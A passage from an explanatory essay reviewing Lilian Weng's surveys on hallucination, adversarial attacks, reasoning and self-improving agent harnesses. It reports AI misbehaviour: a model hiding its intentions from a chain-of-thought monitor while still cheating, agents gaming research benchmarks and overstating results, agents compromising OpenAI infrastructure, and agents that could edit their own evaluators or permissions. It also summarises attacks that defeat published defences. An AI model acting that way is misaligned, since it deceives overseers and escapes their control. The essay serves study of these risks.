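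and the score is zero if $S = 0$. Suppose that a source supports 16 of an answer's 20 facts, and that $K = 32$. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and $F_1@K$ is $0.8/1.3$, or about 0.62. If the model removes its four unsupported facts, the score rises only to 0.67. If it doubles the length of the answer at the same precision, the score rises to 0.89, although the answer now contains eight unsupported facts. A developer who trains a model on this score with a high $K$ would therefore encourage long answers.

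Automatic checkers may also count a true but obscure claim as unsupported, or accept a false claim that the source repeats. They usually give a wrong medical dose no more weight than a wrong birthplace. They can miss cases where facts that are true separately mislead together, such as a biography that combines the lives of two people with the same name. The checker is usually a language model itself, with the same biases as other model judges.

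SelfCheckGPT looks for hallucinations without using an outside source. It samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of possible hallucination, since invented details tend to vary. It can miss a popular misconception that the model has learned, because the model may repeat it in every answer.

### Retrieval, self-verification and factuality training

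Weng covers retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, more fully than any other remedy for hallucination. In a variant called RARR, a model writes an answer, then searches for evidence and changes only the parts the evidence contradicts. Self-RAG trains a model to decide when to search and to judge whether a passage supports its output. WebGPT and GopherCite cite sources so people can check their answers. GopherCite also declines to answer if a reward model gives its best attempt a low score.

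Self-verification uses no outside documents. In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers these questions and revises the draft. This works better if the model cannot see the draft while answering these questions, because otherwise it tends to repeat its mistakes. The method can recover only knowledge that the model already had but failed to use in the draft.

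Factuality training changes the model itself. Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt, scored their claims and trained the model to prefer the more accurate answers. Scores based on Wikipedia worked better than scores based on the model's own confidence. FLAME found that ordinary RLHF made biographies less factual because human raters often prefer longer, more detailed answers. It first tried to correct this by using answers written with the help of retrieved documents as good examples. The results were poor, probably because those answers contained facts new to the model, the problem Gekhman's team had identified. Training on the model's own answers, scored with FActScore, worked better.

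Such training uses a factuality measure as a proxy reward, which carries the risks Weng later described in her reward hacking survey. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that existing remedies often make models worse at open-ended writing and other tasks. Their RL method checks the whole answer against retrieved documents and gives a reward of one if it is entirely correct and zero otherwise, so a model can't earn partial credit by surrounding a false claim with true ones.

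### Why models guess

The second demand, admitting ignorance, requires a model to have some idea of what it knows. Weng cites evidence that larger models do. In experiments by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers they gave a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time, but RLHF made calibration worse.

Weng's section on causes deals with training data and fine-tuning, and does not consider how tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this their main argument, after explaining why errors arise in the first place. They compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors, then

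$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of a pre-trained model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the model's error rate when its probabilities are used to tell valid statements from errors in an equal mix of the two, and $\delta$ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, the last two terms are small, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A model that misjudges 10% of the statements in that mix must therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect errors on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if the data contain no mistakes.

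Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Retrieval does not remove the incentive, because when a search finds nothing, guessing still scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

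They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt such rules, since developers may neglect a separate hallucination test if better behaviour lowers their scores elsewhere. Their proof shows that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary grading. It does not show how much of current models' guessing comes from the tests, which would require training similar models under different rules.

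Other researchers stress different causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats confident fabrication as a form of reward hacking, because reward models inherit raters' preference for fluent, confident answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. That proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues do not count "I don't know" as an error, so a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining. The two results are compatible, but only Kalai and colleagues' definition matches Weng's demand that a model admit when it does not know.

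### Hallucination rates in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, publishes a widely quoted "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gives 6 wrong answers and declines 4 has a rate of 60%. A model that gets 40 right, gives 6 wrong answers and declines 54 has a rate of 10%, although it makes just as many false statements and is much less useful.

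In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% on the October version of the test, the lowest of any model. That version left out questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the wide gap suggests that leading models differ greatly in how readily they admit ignorance.

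The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, each wrong answer carries a penalty of one point, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, although it has the highest accuracy, at 68%. By these figures, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, and Carbon about 5%.

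Comparisons over time need care because most models have lower net scores on the October version than on the earlier one. Artificial Analysis attributes this to the removal of easy questions, not to any decline in the models. The benchmark tests factual recall, and its rates may not apply to long answers or to models that can search the web.

### Attacks as control of a model's output

Hallucination tests mostly use ordinary questions, while tests of resistance to attack use adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce output its developers tried to prevent. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (October 2023), Weng writes that attacking a language model essentially means controlling it to produce a certain type of unsafe content.

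This view goes back to two of her posts from 2021. *Controllable Neural Text Generation* (January 2021) covers how to steer the topic, style or tone of a model's text, and *Reducing Toxicity in Language Models* (March 2021) covers how to detect and remove abusive text. Developers and attackers can use similar techniques for opposite purposes. For example, Weng's 2023 survey describes a search method that can find either inputs that make a model fail or prompts that help it perform a task.

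Weng considers attacks made while a model is in use and its weights are fixed. She leaves out attacks that corrupt training data or extract private information from a model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the replies. Images are easier to attack than text because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, while a word can only be replaced by another word.

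White-box and black-box attacks are not fully separate, because some attacks developed on open models also worked on commercial models whose weights were secret. Weng notes that those open models had been trained on ChatGPT conversations, so the attack on ChatGPT was closer to a white-box attack than it appeared. The result is therefore weaker evidence that such attacks would work on unrelated models.

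Measuring an attack's success is also difficult because it requires deciding whether a reply is harmful. Researchers often use a classifier for this. An attacking model trained by RL may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes instead of the target's weaknesses, so a high success rate can be another result of reward hacking.

### Robust training and the cost of defences

Weng presents a formula that Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017 for training classifiers to resist attack:

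$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the classifier's weights, and $L$ is its loss, a measure of error. The inner part finds the change $\delta$, within a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, that makes the loss largest. The outer part finds the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss.

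Suppose classifier A has a loss of 0.1 on ordinary inputs and 0.9 under the worst permitted change, while B has losses of 0.3 and 0.4. Ordinary training favours A and robust training favours B, which is safer under attack but less accurate on ordinary inputs. For images, the set of permitted changes $\mathcal{S}$ can be all changes too small to notice. Text has no such simple limit, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it. The robustness guarantee covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$.

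For language models, the closest equivalent is adversarial training, which adds known attacks to the training data along with safe replies. Weng writes that researchers consider it the strongest defence, but that it trades off against performance. In one experiment by Neel Jain and colleagues, also training the model away from harmful replies made its writing much worse and barely reduced successful attacks.

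Defences that need fewer resources also have drawbacks. Instructions to behave responsibly can make a model too cautious in creative writing. Filters that reject strange-looking text catch many automatically generated attacks, but attackers can try more natural wording, though this usually makes their attacks less successful. Paraphrasing a user's message may slightly reduce the quality of the reply. Splitting the message's words into smaller tokens cut one attack's success rate from over 90% to about 40%, which is still high if the attacker can try repeatedly.

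Weng called this part of her survey a brief look and said the topic needed a separate post. Two other works suggest caution about the results. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that defences for earlier kinds of models had limited effect against attacks adapted to them. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), Schwinn and colleagues used a recently proposed defence to show how easily researchers can overestimate robustness.

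In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and defeated most of them in over 90% of attempts, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Anthropic had more success with *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), trained filters that examine a model's inputs and outputs. In automated tests, the filters reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They added about 24% to the computation required and increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. A few participants in a public challenge still got past them.

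## Demonstrations and benchmarks of agents, reasoning and self-improvement

Tests of hallucination and resistance to attack mostly evaluate single replies. Weng's surveys of agents, reasoning and self-improvement cover systems that work through many steps. These surveys draw largely on demonstrations and benchmark scores. A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, but not how often it fails. A benchmark measures how often a system succeeds on a fixed set of tasks, usually ones that a program can grade.

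### Agents with planning, memory and tools

These surveys grew out of *Prompt Engineering* (March 2023), which covers how to steer a language model through its input without changing its weights. Weng calls this an empirical science because the effect of a technique can vary a lot between models. Three months later, in *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents*, she turned from single prompts to programs that call a model repeatedly to reach a goal. She describes the model as the agent's brain and adds three components: planning, memory and tool use.

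Planning means dividing a large task into smaller ones and learning from earlier steps. In ReAct, the model alternates between writing down its reasoning, taking an action and reading the result. This worked better than acting without written reasoning. Reflexion stops a run that is not making progress, has the model write down what went wrong and keeps up to three such notes for later attempts. In LLM+P, the model translates the problem into a formal language, conventional planning software solves it, and the model translates the plan back.

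An agent's short-term memory is the text that fits in the model's input. Its long-term memory is an outside database in which software stores each passage as a vector. To recall something, the software turns the query into a vector and looks for the stored vectors that have the largest inner product with it. An exact search of a large database is slow, so agents usually use an approximate search that is much faster but slightly less accurate.

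Tools let a model search the web, run code or control other software, but the model has to use them properly. In one early experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to call a calculator, but the model often failed to extract the right numbers from problems stated in words.

ChemCrow, a chemistry agent with 13 expert-designed tools, shows how hard such systems are to evaluate. A language model acting as judge rated it about equal to GPT-4, but human experts rated it far higher for completeness and chemical correctness. Weng suggests that the judge lacked the expertise to recognise flaws in the solutions. Researchers can correct a judge's bias towards the first answer by swapping the order of the answers, but this does not make up for a lack of chemistry knowledge.

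The framework became a common way to explain agents. *Lecture 10*, from a university course on language processing, introduces them with a "famous picture" from Weng. The documentation of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, uses the post as its sample web page. These examples show that teachers and programmers knew the post, but they don't show that its three-part division leads to better agents.

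Weng was cautious about the agents of 2023. Their input could hold little information about past events, and they adapted their plans poorly after unexpected errors and often made formatting mistakes. Much of the demonstration code existed only to interpret the model's output.

### More computation for each answer

*Why We Think* (2025) surveys test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A Transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it generates, so a model with 10 billion parameters performs about 20 billion operations for a one-token answer. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning first adds about 20 trillion operations, and the model can write more reasoning for a harder problem.

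Weng treats the reasoning as a hidden variable $z$ between the problem $x$ and the answer $y$:

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The probability that a model gives a particular answer depends on how likely it is to write each possible line of reasoning and how likely it is to give that answer afterwards. Multiplying these two probabilities for each line of reasoning and adding the results gives the total. If a model chooses a sound approach 70% of the time and then answers correctly 90% of the time, while its other approach succeeds only 10% of the time, its overall accuracy is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1$, or 66%. Training can make the sound approach more likely. Without further training, a developer can instead sample several lines of reasoning and combine the answers.

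The simplest such method, parallel sampling with a majority vote, needs no outside check on the answers. If a question has two possible answers and each of five independent samples is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

At $p = 0.6$ this is 68%, and at $p = 0.4$ it is 32%. Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. Samples from one model are not fully independent, so the benefit is usually smaller than the formula gives.

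In sequential revision, the model instead reviews and corrects its previous answer. This can repair a mistake that would recur in many separate attempts, but it is slower and can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Jie Huang and colleagues found that models performed worse when simply asked to correct themselves. To improve, the models needed outside feedback, such as the results of running their code.

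Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that revision alone worked best on easier questions, while harder ones often needed a mixture of revision and parallel sampling. They also compared a small model using extra test-time compute with a model 14 times larger that answered directly. The small model could close the gap on easy and medium questions, but much less so on hard ones. It had a clear advantage only when far fewer tokens were generated in use than were used in pre-training, because extra reasoning uses compute for every answer, while a larger model is trained only once.

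DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned through RL to reason at greater length. Lil'Log describes how its developers first trained a base model on thousands of worked examples, then used RL to reward correct answers and the right format. They used that model to generate new examples, kept the good ones and added material on writing and factual questions. They then retrained the base model on the resulting 800,000 samples and ran a final round of RL. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on several reasoning benchmarks.

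The DeepSeek team showed that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning without worked examples. The model learned to write longer reasoning, notice its mistakes and try other approaches, and several open projects reproduced this. But answers to mathematics and programming problems are easy to check, so the method's success there is weak evidence that it would work on tasks such as creative writing, which Weng lists as an open problem.

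Longer reasoning does not always improve accuracy. Researchers made a model called s1 reason for longer by adding the word "wait" when it was about to stop, and its accuracy rose. When they instead sampled repeatedly until the reasoning reached a set length, accuracy was lower when the reasoning was longer, possibly because a model writes more when it has started badly.

### Whether the chain of thought explains the answer

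Developers can read a chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this in two main ways. Some alter or cut short the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model probably did not depend on that text. Others add a misleading hint to the question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the model mentions the hint.

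Models depend on their written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Models trained to reason acknowledge hints more often than ordinary models do, but they still leave out influences that changed their answers. A chain of thought can therefore be useful evidence of misbehaviour even when it is not a full account of the model's computation. A harmless-looking one does not prove that nothing went wrong.

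A model's written reasoning can become less informative if developers train on it. When researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable, it still cheated sometimes but learned to hide its intentions. Weng advises using such rewards very cautiously or not at all.

### From agents to harnesses

In her July 2026 survey, Weng compares a harness to an operating system, which hides complicated machinery behind a simple interface. She describes three design patterns:

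- **Workflow automation.** The agent plans, acts, tests the result and tries again until it reaches its goal, asking the user for clarification when necessary.
- **Files as memory.** The agent saves experiment logs, code changes and error reports in files and reads them when needed, because together they would not fit in the model's input.
- **Sub-agents and background jobs.** A main agent starts other agents or long-running programs, checks their logs, stops those that fail and combines the results.

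The file pattern addresses the memory problem Weng described in 2023 and requires only skills coding models already have. It also supports the third pattern, since an agent can recover from an interruption if its sub-agents have saved their work. The harness adds workflow design, evaluation, permission controls and lasting records of the system's state to the earlier framework.

Weng expects near-term self-improvement to begin with developers automating improvements to the harness, rather than with models directly rewriting their weights. Better harnesses would then help agents do the research that produces better models. Some harness features may eventually become part of the model, much as careful prompt wording became less important once models followed instructions better.

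Several systems already improve harness code while leaving the model unchanged. An early one, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), starts with an improver $I$, a program that uses a language model $M$ to improve other programs. Since the improver is itself a program, it can work on its own code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\,I_{t-1};\,M)$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces on a set of tasks. Performance rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Weng concludes that a recursive structure is not enough without a sufficiently capable model. In the later Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents edited their own harnesses, and the system kept the best versions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the fixed model, its score on the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%.

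Other researchers change the model and the harness together. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), submitted on the date of Weng's post, uses RL to improve the weights, the harness and task solutions at the same time. *SIA*, the combined system whose evidence Weng had called provisional, justifies this approach on the grounds that harness edits mostly fix routine software problems, such as retries and output parsing, and rarely add expert reasoning that the model lacks. If so, harness improvement may come first, as Weng predicts, but have limited benefits until the model improves too.

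### Self-Harness and its held-out scores

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, provide a detailed test of harness improvement. They keep the model's weights fixed and repeat three stages:

1. **Weakness mining.** The model attempts a set of "held-in" tasks. The system groups its failures by what the test rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed and what underlying habit was responsible. Two runs that both time out can therefore fall into different groups.
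2. **Harness proposal.** The same model receives these groups, the parts of the harness it may edit, behaviour that it should preserve and a summary of earlier attempts. It proposes several small edits, each aimed at one weakness.
3. **Proposal validation.** The system tests each edit on the held-in tasks and on "held-out" tasks, whose records the model never sees. It accepts an edit only if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. It then merges the accepted edits.

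The edits were mostly practical. One told MiniMax M2.5 to create the required output file early, and another stopped Qwen3.5 from repeating a failed command unchanged. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, the held-out pass rates rose as follows:

| Model | Initial harness | Final harness | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% | 61.9% | 21.4 |
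| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% | 38.1% | 14.3 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 14.2 |

The percentages are consistent with 21 held-out tasks run twice each, which would make the gains nine, six and six more passes out of 42. The held-out scores are also used to decide which edits to keep, so they are not an independent final test. Ignoring ties, an edit with no real effect would pass the acceptance rule about a quarter of the time if random variation were equally likely to raise or lower each score. Repeated runs reduce the influence of luck on each decision, but only a third set of tasks, kept aside until the end, would give an independent measure of the final harness.

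*HarnessTTT* (2026), which describes a related system for scientific problems, makes a similar point. If a system always keeps its best solution, its score under a fixed evaluator cannot fall, but this does not show that the part proposing new solutions has improved.

Selection is unlikely to explain all of Self-Harness's gains. On AppWorld, where agents work across several applications, GLM-5's held-out score rose from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 tasks. Its gain on SWE-bench Verified was only 1.5 points, or one more pass in 66 attempts. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started from minimal harnesses, so the results do not show that the models could improve a harness that experts had refined. They also acknowledge that accepted edits may reflect the particular benchmark, and that more consequential changes would need stricter checks.

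### Evaluators and permissions outside the loop

Self-improving systems can also engage in reward hacking. An agent that can edit its evaluator could make a bad change look good, and one that can edit its permissions could remove the limits on its actions. Weng therefore argues that the agent should not be able to change its evaluator or permissions. She also recommends held-out tests, audits of the agent's actions and human review of important decisions, but leaves open how much of this oversight developers can automate.

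*HarnessTTT* applies part of this advice. The tools it generates cannot access the evaluator's code, the correct answers or the network, and they must pass checks before the system uses them. These measures prevent some obvious forms of cheating, but an agent may still find a solution that scores well for the wrong reasons.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a recent study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, shows that these are practical concerns. The researchers had agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, but the researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of cases, which they excluded. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others secretly used benchmark data.

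Permissions failed at OpenAI in the same month as Weng's post. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. OpenAI does not say that the agents had edited their own harnesses, but the incident shows that controls can fail even when they are outside the agent.

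### Automated research and research taste

Weng considers weak evaluators one of the main obstacles to self-improvement. Programs can quickly check whether code runs faster, but not whether a research question is worth asking. She also says agents lack research taste, the judgment needed to frame problems, design experiments and decide which surprising results to pursue. She cites a study in which human experts selected four research ideas for agents to carry out. Only one led to a completed paper, and the agents sometimes reported success when their experiments had failed.

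*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that partly separates these two obstacles. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could measure their progress and spend thousands of dollars on experiments, but the best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents also overstated their results in their reports.

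A measurable goal was therefore not enough. This suggests that weak evaluators are not the only obstacle. But the test used only one human method, chosen from published work that had already succeeded, and most human researchers might also fail to match it in one project. Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results don't reliably measure the ability to invent.

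*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* covers two case studies in which agents spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the results using expert judgment instead of a score. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Experts can recognise weaknesses that no benchmark measures, though two projects are too few to estimate a success rate.

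*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' research taste by asking them to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original test, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Random guessing on that many independent pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best result is weak evidence of ability.

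The human standard is also uncertain, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by adding discussions, keeping only confident judgments and choosing pairs with a clear difference in score. These choices made the benchmark more reliable but removed many of the close decisions that researchers face. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred projects would have produced better research.

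OpenAI, which Weng rejoined in July 2026, describes faster progress inside the company. In September it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, a figure that measures how long agents ran rather than how much useful research they produced.

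People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, so this measure shares some weaknesses with other model judges. Researchers also ran more experiments, but they had much more computing power than before. OpenAI acknowledges that such figures may not mean that research is progressing equally fast.

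These results fit Weng's view that agents can do much of the work while people still provide direction. The results may soon stop holding for newer models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities in public models were also becoming harder to measure.
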